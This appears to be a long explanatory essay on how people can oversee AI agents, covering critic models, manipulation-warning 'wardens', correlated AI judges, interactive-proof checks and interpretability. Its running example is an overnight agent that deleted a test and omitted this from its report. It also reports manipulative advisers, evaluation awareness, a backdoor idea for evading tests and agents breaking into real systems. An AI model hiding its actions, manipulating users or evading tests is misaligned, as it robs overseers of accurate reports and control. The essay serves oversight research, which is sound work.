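The overnight agent left the deleted test out of its summary, and a separate summariser can leave things out too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, cites evidence that clinical summaries written by language models contained invented material in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. At that omission rate, a doctor who reads 20 summaries has about an even chance of seeing at least one with an omission. A summary can also reverse the meaning of its source even when every statement in it appears in the source.

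Layout also affects what readers notice, and people are poor judges of which layout helps them. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions to maths, logic and factual problems in six formats. All the solutions originally reached the right answer, but the researchers planted a single error in some.

| Format | Chosen as favourite | False alarms on sound solutions | Planted error located |
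|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Step-by-step, with a score for agreement across attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The most popular format was one of the worst for finding errors. Participants most often named the series of smaller problems as the best format for pinpointing errors, but it produced the most false alarms.

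Each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, so about three people could account for the gap between 7.7% and 20.8%. The researchers also planted errors in the factual problems in only two of the six formats, which makes the last column uneven. Still, testing a review tool on planted errors is a better way to choose one than asking reviewers which display they like.

### Critics, from 2022 to 2026

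OpenAI researchers did much of the early work on AI critics. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to write critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws in deliberately misleading summaries written by humans. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but even they seemed able to detect some flaws that their critiques didn't mention.

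In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a model to critique computer code, partly using bugs that people had inserted and described. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the critic's comments to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

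Both studies suggested that a person with an AI assistant would catch more errors than a person without one. A much larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), is less encouraging. Illingworth (2026) reports in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* that researchers from Stanford and AISI collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people, who checked AI answers for factual errors, bias and unsafe actions. Some worked alone and others had one of two AI assistants.

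Overall accuracy was 62.5% without help and 61.7% and 64.5% with the two assistants. But on questions that the AI model paired with each assistant got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with one assistant and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the other. Gains on questions the AI got right roughly offset these losses, so an overseer who tracked only the average would have seen almost no change.

People's error rate on detailed plans containing unsafe actions rose from 10.3% to 18.8% with one assistant and to 15.1% with the other, while their accuracy on safe plans improved. One assistant offered a ranked list of possible answers. When its top suggestion was wrong but a lower one was right, people who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another.

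Illingworth presents the drop as an effect of the assistance, but the paper describes the figures as observational comparisons, which can't establish causation. Results also varied widely by task. Both assistants raised accuracy by more than 30 points on one set of questions, but one lowered it by 26 points on a set about facts. Neither assistant could search the web, though the models in the comparison could. An assistant with less information than the model it helps to check is poorly placed to correct it.

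### Agents that audit other models

An auditing agent tests a model without waiting for a finished piece of work. It tries many prompts, looks for bad behaviour and reports what it finds.

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of Transluce, argues that overseers need specialised AI assistants because general chatbots will be superhuman at oversight only once AI is superhuman at nearly everything, which is too late. AI has progressed fastest where training data is plentiful, and Steinhardt thinks oversight can generate its own data because many of its tasks are hard to do but easy to check. For example, finding a prompt that makes a model encourage self-harm may take a search through millions of words, but someone who has the prompt can check that it works by running it.

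Developers could train an auditing agent on whether its discoveries hold up, without making it more capable in general. Steinhardt reports that a specialised model with 8 billion parameters outperformed GPT-4 at describing what parts of a network respond to. If small models are enough, organisations that don't build frontier models, and have no product to protect, could make their own tools. Steinhardt would judge such an assistant by whether its users can then answer probing questions about the overseen model, which is a stricter test than whether they found the assistant helpful.

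The argument is strongest for discoveries that anyone can reproduce. It is weaker when nobody can easily tell whether a discovery is real, for instance when a model may be deliberately underperforming in safety research. Steinhardt hopes people can break such questions into simpler ones they can check. In many of the examples, another language model decides whether the behaviour counts as harmful, so the auditing agent could learn to produce results that model labels harmful even when they aren't. The agent can prove that a behaviour exists by finding it, but an unsuccessful search gives little evidence about behaviour it didn't look for.

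Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that an automated audit involves many judgement calls. The agent decides which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation, how to interpret what the model does, and how to present the results. Analysts in Anthropic's coin-flip trial left the same sort of defensible choices to their agent.

### A warning during the conversation

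In *LLM Wardens* (2026), Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues tested a tool that advises a person during a conversation with a possibly manipulative AI. The tool, called a warden, is a second language model that reads each message. It can privately warn the person but can't block or change anything.

Each of the 120 participants made four decisions with an AI adviser: whom to hire, how much file access to give a coding agent, which strategy to pitch to a board, and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, chosen at random, the adviser had a hidden aim, such as promoting the weaker candidate or a fund with a high broker's fee. The adviser was Gemini 3 Flash. Half the design included a warden, which was the older, weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

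The manipulative adviser succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The drop was between 38 and 45 percentage points in three of the decisions, and 19 points in the hiring decision, where it was not statistically significant.

The warden also made people warier of honest advisers, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points on average. In hiring, it misclassified ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. Some of this caution was harmless or useful, since people who refused an honest coding agent access to a folder usually offered to send it the files it needed.

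A warden's value depends on how common manipulation is. It would prevent about 35 bad decisions in 100 manipulative conversations and spoil about nine good decisions in 100 honest ones. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the warden is worth having only if more than about one conversation in five is manipulative. If one in 50 is, the warden is worth having only if being manipulated does about 12 times as much harm as rejecting good advice. That could easily be true of a decision to release a model, but probably not of everyday coding.

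Wachowiak and colleagues also ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations in which a language model played the person. Manipulation succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden, 13.5% of those with a weak warden and 10.8% of those with a warden as capable as the manipulator. So a warden can reduce manipulation without being as capable as the manipulator. However, the simulated targets poorly predicted what people did, and it isn't clear whether people responded to the content of the warnings or just to having a warden there.

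A warden can recognise pressure, flattery or a suspiciously one-sided argument. It would have more trouble catching the problem in the overnight agent's calm report that everything passed, because the deleted test appears nowhere in the conversation.

### Why five reviewers may be little better than one

Adding reviewers helps less when their errors overlap, and a short formula shows how much less.

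Suppose K judges are each wrong on a fraction e of cases, and r is the correlation between any two judges' errors. If r is 0, one judge's mistakes tell you nothing about another's. If r is 1, they all fail on exactly the same cases. For each case, take the share of the judges who are wrong. Across cases, this share has a variance of:

e(1 − e)[1 + (K − 1)r] ÷ K

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) uses this formula to explain when juries of AI judges work. If the variance is low, roughly the same small share of judges is wrong on every case, so the majority is nearly always right. If the variance is high, no judge is wrong on most cases, but there are some cases where nearly all of them are.

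With five judges who are each wrong 20% of the time:

| Judges | Error correlation | Variance | Majority wrong | A unanimous verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | 0.16 | 20% | 20% |
| Five | 0 | 0.032 | 6% | 0.1% |
| Five | 0.8 | 0.134 | 17% | 18% |

The formula gives only the variance. The last two columns for the correlated judges also assume that all five give the same verdict on 80% of cases and judge independently on the rest.

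The last column shows the main danger. If five judges all approve a release, they would be wrong about once in a thousand times if they were independent but nearly one time in five if they were correlated, and the overseer would see the same unanimous approval in both cases. Adding more correlated judges barely helps, because at a correlation of 0.8 the variance can never fall below 0.128, however many there are.

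The same calculation applies to two debaters from one model. If each overlooks 20% of flaws and their errors are independent, both overlook 4% of flaws, and the judge hears no objection to those. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, that share rises to about 17%.

### Judges that fail on the same cases

Laddha and colleagues measured how much more accurate a jury of AI judges is than a single judge. They had 16 small open-weight models judge answers to maths, science and general reasoning questions. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time. They formed every three-judge jury from the top five, and the best of these ten juries reached 89.61%, a gain of 0.06 points. The top judges shared most of their mistakes, although the best jury mixed models from two families. The judges were also given the correct answers, which overseers usually don't have.

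Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether judges that work very differently from language models also make different mistakes. They used two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model works like a classifier, giving each permitted answer a probability and writing no reasoning. They compared both with language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on essays, dialogues and chatbot replies that people had already rated.

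For each decision model, they picked the 84 errors it had been most confident about and looked at how the three language models had answered in those cases. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96.0% of the time and as the Decider 86.5% of the time. If the errors had been independent, the figures would have been about 50% and 48%. Each company's more expensive model also repeated most of the errors.

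An "error" here is a disagreement with human raters, who often disagreed with each other. Of Jev's 72 most confident errors on items rated by several people, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. Some of the overlap in the AIs' errors may come from interpreting the criteria as some of the raters did. But an overseer who wants to know what people would think of a model's behaviour still has the same problem, because the second AI confirms the first one's answer.

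Rao and Callison-Burch also cite a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers. If this continues, overseers will find it harder to get an independent second opinion as models improve.

### Mistaking an echo for a second opinion

The overlap does more harm when people don't notice it, a mistake researchers call correlation neglect. A group at MIT led by Dingwen Kong has built a mathematical model of it. Zewe (2026), in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, gives the example of a radiologist who makes a wrong diagnosis and considers it verified because an AI agrees. If the AI only repeated what the radiologist already knew, its agreement adds no evidence, but the radiologist still becomes more confident.

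The engineer can make the same mistake with Bayes' rule. Suppose the agent's summary raises the odds that the conversion is sound from even to 3 to 1, or 75%. A review tool then reads the same summary and approves the work. The probability should stay at 75%, but an engineer who counts the approval as fresh evidence multiplies the odds by three again and gets 9 to 1, or 90%. Counting two more such approvals would bring the odds to 81 to 1, or almost 99%.

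*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) derives when a stronger AI can reduce the accuracy of a person who ignores the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. This can happen once the overlap exceeds 1 − β/2, where β is the weight the person gives the AI as a fraction of what Bayes' rule recommends. The threshold is 0.5 for someone who gives the AI full weight. The workers in the paper's data gave it only 0.285 of the recommended weight, which raises the threshold to about 0.86.

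Distrust therefore protects people from double-counting, but it also makes them underuse good advice. AI help raised those workers' accuracy by 21 points even though they heavily discounted it. Double-counting is a greater danger for overseers who trust their tools and learned most of what they know from a related model.

### Models that help to evaluate themselves

Developers now use models to write and run the tests used to judge whether models are safe. In the system card, or safety report, published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that staff under time pressure had used the model extensively to debug the tools for evaluating it and to analyse the results. Anthropic noted the risk that a misaligned model could influence the tools that measure it, but did not consider this a significant danger for that model.

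Bowkis and colleagues, who work at AISI, argue that the danger exists even without sabotage. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to research whether the next one is safe. The research feeds into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is not scheming. That assessment could be badly wrong even if every paper that goes into it is sound within its own scope.

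In their example, an agent writes ten papers, each giving some evidence that its successor isn't scheming, and all ten rely on the same unproven theory of how models behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the initial probability of scheming is 50%, and each paper alone would halve the odds. Ten independent papers would bring the probability down to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence, the probability is about 5%, 50 times higher.

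Bowkis and colleagues list three sources of such correlation. Agents share weights, training data and reward models, human reviewers share biases, and research papers share methods and assumptions. The last two also affect human research, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in AI research, partly because there will be much more of it. An overseer could have an agent select the few papers that matter most, but would then have to trust the agent's selection.

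They also expect some mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. They argue that such mistakes could happen but don't estimate how often they do. They worry mainly because researchers in most sciences can correct mistakes by trying things and seeing what fails, whereas a failed safety assessment may mean that a dangerous model is released.

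Outside reviewers found a milder version of the problem in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the stealth and the awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested, and that the tests gave only weak support to claims about how the model would behave in deployment.

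The reviewers also describe how a model in use today could weaken a company's safety systems, either deliberately or because staff relied on it too much, and how a later model could exploit the weakness. Evidence about the new model is therefore not enough on its own, and the processes that produced it need checking too. The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and couldn't tell whether it had used the safety case to make a deployment decision or had written it as research, which would call for a lower standard.

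### Finding a reader with different blind spots

AI tools can still help overseers. The warden more than halved the manipulative adviser's success, even though both came from the same family of models. A likely reason is that the adviser was following an instruction to mislead and the warden wasn't. Coming from the same family matters more when both models would make the same honest mistake, or when both picked up the same unwanted aim in training.

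The simplest way to reduce the overlap is to use a tool from a different developer, but Rao and Callison-Burch's results suggest that this doesn't reduce it nearly enough. Developers often train on similar data, and sometimes on the outputs of each other's models. The code that Perplexity released for training its Decider uses an OpenAI model to label some of the examples.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) suggests training an AI on the part of a problem that people's own information doesn't explain. Such a tool could help people more than a general one, even if it is less accurate alone. For the engineer, this might mean a reviewer that specialises in finding what a change leaves out, because people already notice most of what it adds.

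An overseer can test a tool, whatever its origin, on faults whose location is known. McAleese and colleagues did this with inserted bugs. Bowkis and colleagues propose a harder version of this test, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

The faults used to test a review tool have to resemble the mistakes that the overseen agent makes. Suppose a tool approves all sound work and catches 90% of the bugs that engineers plant. Its approval then seems to multiply the odds that the work is sound by ten. If it catches only 20% of the agent's own mistakes, its approval multiplies those odds by 1.25. Engineers can measure how often the tool catches the agent's mistakes by collecting ones found in some other way, such as through a crash or a customer's complaint, and running the tool on the original work.

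## Checks an overseer can run without trusting the model

If an agent reports that 8,633 is 89 times 97, an overseer can check by multiplying the two numbers. The check works equally well whether the agent is honest, careless or lying. Finding the factors of a very large number can take a computer longer than anyone is willing to wait, while multiplying them takes a moment. When a claim is that much easier to check than to produce, an overseer can check it and accept it even from a source they don't trust.

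Few of an agent's claims are that easy to check. The engineer would have to go through forty files to confirm that the overnight conversion kept every check from the old tests. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how a checker can decide whether a claim is true when there is too much material to go through in full.

### Questions the model can't prepare for

In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a claim is true. The verifier doesn't trust the prover and asks it questions before deciding. The method is sound if the verifier rarely accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. It is complete if the verifier nearly always accepts a true claim from an honest prover.

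Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give an example that goes back to the computer scientist Rusins Freivalds in 1977. An agent multiplies two large grids of numbers, A and B, and reports the result, C. Instead of repeating the multiplication, the verifier does the following:

1. Write down a random list of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by the list, then multiply A by the result.
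3. Multiply C by the same list, and compare the two answers.

If C is right, the answers always agree. If even one number in C is wrong, they disagree for at least half of all possible lists. A wrong C therefore has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five rounds. For grids with 1,000 rows and columns, five rounds take less than 2% of the arithmetic needed to multiply A by B.

The agent has to hand over C before the verifier draws any lists. If the agent knew the lists in advance, it could alter C in ways that none of them would reveal.

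### When spot checks are enough

Freivalds' check works because arithmetic defines the right answer. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, study tasks where the right answer depends partly on human judgement, such as whether every passage of a long contract is correct. They want a check that requires a person to judge only a few passages and doesn't require a second AI. They avoid debate because it requires two AIs of similar ability, at least one of them truthful, and they doubt that developers can count on this.

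Other researchers had already proved that no method with a single prover works for every task of this kind. If any one wrong judgement could change the result, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues show that single-prover methods can work if the result is robust, meaning that it stays the same when a small share of the judgements are wrong. In one of their methods, the number of human judgements depends on that share, not on the length of the contract.

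Spot-checking works better when a result is robust, meaning that a few false passages couldn't change it. Suppose a contract has 10,000 passages, and a dishonest model would have to falsify at least 1% of them to change the result. A person who checked 300 passages at random would miss all the false ones about 5% of the time, and 300 checks would work equally well for a contract ten times as long. But if a single false passage could change the result, 300 checks of the original contract would miss it 97% of the time.

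Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects the result from occasional human mistakes. It doesn't help when one hostile clause can ruin a contract, or when one deleted test matters, as in the overnight job.

### A verifier who makes mistakes

Chen and colleagues treat human judgement as correct by definition. In Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's version, the verifier is a person who can get a check wrong:

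1. The overseer fixes the claim, the records it refers to and a maximum number of rounds.
2. In each round, the overseer chooses a check, at least partly at random, and asks the model for the details.
3. The overseer carries out the check. A single failure means rejection.
4. Each pass raises an evidence score, which starts at 1.
5. The overseer accepts the claim if the score reaches a threshold set in advance, and rejects it if the rounds run out first.

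The guarantees depend on three numbers, which someone has to justify for each task. The highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly executed check is q. The lowest chance that the overseer executes a check correctly is c, and the lowest chance that an honest model gives an adequate answer is a. In the worst case, a botched check passes anything, so a false claim passes a real check with a probability of at most:

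q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

Each pass multiplies the score by 1/q̄. The threshold is 1/δ, where δ is the risk of false acceptance that the overseer will tolerate. For a 5% risk, the score has to reach 20. Zhang and colleagues then prove two guarantees:

P(accept, if the claim is false) ≤ δ

P(accept, if the claim is true and the model honest) ≥ a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × a_K c_K

K is the number of checks needed to reach the threshold, and it cannot exceed the maximum number of rounds. The overseer accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the model does. The overseer accepts a true claim with at least the probability that, in every round, the model answers adequately and the overseer checks correctly.

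The reasoning behind the first guarantee resembles a rule about gambling. Someone who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, whatever their strategy. Similarly, the evidence score for a false claim can't grow on average, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, even if the model adapts its answers to everything that has happened so far.

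### Twenty requirements and sixty checks

Zhang and colleagues' main example is a conference schedule that a model has written and labelled free of conflicts. Before questioning the model, the organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker is in two places at once. In each round, the organiser draws a requirement at random, asks the model to point to the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If Lee's keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and Lee's panel starts at 10:15, the schedule fails the speaker requirement whatever the model writes.

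Suppose there are 20 requirements and the schedule breaks at least one. A random check has at least a 1/20 chance of finding a broken one, so the schedule has at most a 0.95 to the 60th power, or 4.6%, chance of passing 60 checks. Suppose also that the organiser gets 1% of checks wrong. A sound schedule passes all 60 only if the organiser never wrongly fails an item, which has a probability of 0.99 to the 60th power, or 55%.

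| Review of 20 requirements | Bad schedule accepted, at most | Sound schedule accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 60 random checks, no mistakes | 4.6% | 100% |
| 60 random checks, 1% mistakes | 4.8% | 55% |
| The same, but a second person re-examines every failure | 4.9% | 99% |
| Every requirement once, 1% mistakes | 1% | 82% |

The organiser's mistakes hardly affect the risk of accepting a bad schedule, but they cause nearly half the sound ones to be rejected. The third row adds a second person's check of each failure to Zhang and colleagues' method, which rejects at the first failure. If that person also errs 1% of the time, independently of the organiser, the second check prevents most of the wrongful rejections with very little downside.

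The last row shows that random checking is a poor choice for a short list. It's more useful when the list is long and a bad result would break many of the requirements. If a schedule broke 500 of 10,000 requirements, 60 random checks would find at least one broken requirement about 95% of the time.

The schedule in the paper has 100 requirements for ten sessions. If the reviewer executes 90% of checks correctly, reaching a 5% risk would take 332 passed checks, far more than the 20 rounds that Zhang and colleagues allow. They point out that checking all 100 requirements once would settle the question if nobody made mistakes. The organiser can also follow up on suspicious entries, but only the random draws provide guaranteed evidence. If four of every five rounds were follow-ups, the number of passed checks needed would rise to 1,663.

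Breaking a claim into small checks can still be better than doing one big check, because people make fewer mistakes on easy tasks. In another of the paper's examples, Zhang and colleagues assume human error rates under which a person who multiplies two grids directly gets it right 93.8% of the time, leaving up to a 6.2% risk of accepting a wrong result. With the same total effort, five of Freivalds' checks reduce the risk to 3.3% and still accept at least 91% of correct results. But direct multiplication also meets their targets if they halve the mental load they assumed for it.

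Their simulations had no human participants, so they can't supply better figures. A second language model played the verifier and questioned the first about its answers to exam questions. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 7 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 47 wrong first answers without a revision, and 101 of its 151 right ones. On a harder exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. The verifier also used its own judgement instead of running prescribed checks or keeping an evidence score, so the simulations didn't test the guarantees.

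This method needs a complete list of requirements that didn't come from the model. For the overnight job, the overseer can get one from the version history, which contains the name of every old test. A program can compare those names with the new files in a second and would find the deleted test. A person has to judge whether the surviving tests still check the same things, but could do this for a random sample.

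### Four sources of evidence

In the earlier calculation, an independent test cut false acceptances by more than half even though the model adapted to it. Real checks differ in how much the model can influence the evidence.

| Check | What it needs | What it misses | Did the model write the evidence? | Did it select the evidence? | Could it anticipate the check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests with known answers | Cases that someone else has solved | Behaviour outside the tests | Its answers, but not the answer key | No | Yes, if it recognises a test |
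| Formal proof | A precise statement and a reliable checking program | Anything the statement leaves out | Often the whole proof | Only if it chose the statement | Yes, but a wrong proof still fails |
| Random sample of raw records | Complete logs that the model can't edit | Rare events and hidden reasons | Its messages and commands, but not the log itself | No | It may expect a check, but not know which records |
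| Reading the model's internals | Access to the model and tested tools | Whatever the tools can't decode | Not as a message to anyone | No | Possibly, if training has rewarded evading the tools |

**Tests with known answers** are easy to score, but how far to trust them depends on what the overseer wants to know. In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), alignment researcher Evan Hubinger distinguishes capability tests, which measure whether a model could do something if it tried, from alignment tests, which measure whether it would try. A model that recognises either kind of test could deliberately give a misleading result.

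A developer who suspects that a model is hiding what it knows about biological weapons can train it on the correct answers to a random half of the questions in a capability test, then test it on the other half. Hubinger expects this to bring out hidden knowledge, because a model would need an intricate understanding of how training changes it to resist. The method doesn't work for alignment tests, because training a model to behave a certain way can't show whether it would have behaved that way without the training.

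Some answers are easier to check than to produce, and this can even help a model evade alignment tests. Hubinger cites Paul Christiano's example of a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of a particular enormous number. Evaluators can't create that situation because they can't find the factors, but the model could recognise them by multiplying them together.

Current models seem to notice tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated behaviour audits. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticises Anthropic for not reporting whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic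 lists as a limit of its risk assessment that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

**Formal proofs** are the best protection against a dishonest author, because their language is so exact that a program can check every step. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The model's honesty doesn't matter here, because the program would reject a false step from anyone.

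A person still has to check that the formal statement means what it should. Fermat's theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Software requirements are harder to state formally. After the overnight job, a proof that every new test passes would be valid but would not cover the deleted test. Nobody knows how to write "this model does not deceive its users" as a formal statement.

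**Random samples of raw records** work well for finding fairly common problems. In tests of how well models can hack, UK AISI found 19 cases of unsanctioned behaviour in 10 of 122 runs. In one run, an agent proposed a malicious code change to a real public project on GitHub. Staff reviewed every run, using automated scans and expert reading. If they had read only 10 runs at random, they would have had a 41% chance of missing all ten problem runs. Reading 30 would have cut that chance to 5%.

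Sampling fails when problems are rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had a 98% chance of missing all three.

A targeted search can find rare events, but only in the records it covers. While preparing material for METR, Anthropic staff noticed that the company's search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others as serious, though the result relies partly on Claude's judgement of its own records. Anthropic has since given METR wide access to its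 transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, so the company doesn't select everything METR sees.

**Reading a model's internals** could reveal things it never puts into words, because its internal activity is part of how it works and not a message to an overseer. The tools are still far from complete. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports that researchers found more than 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, in which case the researchers had found at most about 3%.

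Amodei also describes an exercise in which one team secretly gave a model a flaw and several others had to find it. More than one team succeeded, and some used tools for reading the model's internals. The result is encouraging, but the flaw was planted, and the teams knew there was something to find, which overseers don't usually know in advance.

### Can internals convince anyone?

Researchers disagree about how much evidence from internals could achieve on its own. In Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that it probably wouldn't persuade enough people to take drastic action, such as withdrawing a model. He imagines a tool that reads a model's internals and warns that a planned action would have terrible consequences, which the model probably intends. If people studied the action and couldn't see the harm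 even after someone explained it, Greenblatt doubts that they would act on the warning, even if strong theory and good test results supported the tool.

Amodei argues that if a model might be deceiving people, they can't rely on its outward behaviour, and compares doing so to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. In 2025, Amodei wrote that nobody had solid evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power in truly real-world conditions, because nobody could catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts. That left theoretical arguments, which some people found compelling and others laughable. Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" that would reveal most of a model's problems, and wrote that Anthropic aimed to detect them reliably by 2027.

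The two positions differ less than they seem to. Suppose a tool that reads the model's internals flags deception as the overnight agent writes that everything passes. The engineer probably couldn't get the agent withdrawn on that signal alone, but it would be a good reason to compare the old and new files. The comparison would reveal the deleted test, which is evidence that anyone on the team can understand. Greenblatt agrees that internals could be useful for this, but warns that people who search hard enough for bad behaviour might be able to make any model look bad.

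They disagree about harm that people can't recognise even when they look directly at it. Greenblatt may be right that evidence of such harm wouldn't persuade a board or a government, but the evidence could still be correct. An overseer with the authority to restrict a model could act on it alone, and Greenblatt accepts that staff who believed it could tighten their safeguards. Companies could also commit in advance to respond to a particular signal, so that no one would have to argue for a response after it appeared.

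Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, is less hopeful than Amodei. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that tools for reading a model's internals have flaws as serious as those of behavioural tests, and that neither is likely to provide highly reliable protection against superintelligent systems. He still wants both, because reading internals can add a "de-correlated signal", one that tends to fail in different cases. Such a signal would be valuable to an overseer whose other tools share the model's blind spots, even if it were often wrong.

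Events in 2026 give each side some support. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The reason was the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, behaviour that people could read about and understand. But the 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 came from its internals. It is a reason for overseers to be careful with good results on behavioural tests, and they might not have learned this from the behaviour alone.

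### Motives and distant effects

Even a complete record of what a model did may not show why it did it. In the four incidents Anthropic found, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to real systems. It may have believed its targets were simulated, or it may have had doubts and carried on. The logs can show which systems Claude entered, but the most direct evidence of what it believed is the reasoning that Claude itself wrote.

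AISI's tests raised the same difficulty. Nine of the ten problem runs involved Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined those nine transcripts for what they showed about the model's alignment. Although the actions were already known, this took close study of each case, which an overseer can't repeat for every decision an agent makes.

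Zhang and colleagues' method can't replace such a study. It needs a check with a known probability of catching a false claim, however the model responds. The claim might be that a model behaved well because it shares its overseers' aims, but a model that only wanted their approval would behave the same way whenever it thought they were watching. Rerunning the task under different conditions can rule out some explanations, but nobody can say how likely this is to catch a false account of the model's motives.

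Claims about the distant future are no easier to check. An agent might recommend a training change, claiming it will keep later models honest for years. Nobody can draw a random sample from those years, and one serious failure could outweigh thousands of good decisions, so the claim isn't robust in Chen and colleagues' sense. Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgements and claims about how a program behaves on every possible input from their guarantees.

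There is no known easy way to check claims of either kind, but an overseer can rely on them less. The engineer can't verify why the agent deleted the test, but can require approval before it deletes any more, which works whatever the reason was.

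## Keeping human knowledge of AI systems that does not come from them

Requiring approval for deletions protects the engineer only if the engineer can tell a harmless deletion from a harmful one. Other checks also depend on what people know. For example, someone has to think of comparing the old test names with the new files, and then decide whether a missing test matters. An engineer who wrote some of the old tests would probably know, but one who has only read the agent's summaries might have to ask the agent.

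### What control-room operators lost

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants and aircraft in which a computer was in control while a person watched, ready to take over if something went wrong.

An experienced operator could move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner made it swing around the target. But skills fade without practice, so an expert who had only been watching could become a beginner again. Operators also tended to take over from the computer when something was already wrong, which called for more skill than usual.

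Operators of automated plants also lost knowledge of the process they oversaw. People most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. AI companies may now be relying in the same way on engineers who learned to program before agents wrote most of the code.

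Watching turned out to be a difficult job. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also had to judge whether the computer's decisions were acceptable, even though companies had installed it because it made better decisions than the operators did.

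Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on operator training. Operators could run the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so the training would have to teach general strategies.

Unlike a chemical plant operator, an engineer reviewing code usually has hours to decide and doesn't need fast manual skills. Bainbridge's point about physical skill therefore matters less here than the point that people keep knowledge by using it.

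### Learning a library with AI help

Bainbridge's operators lost skills they once had, whereas Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people who work with AI acquire the skills in the first place. They recruited 52 developers who programmed in Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once.

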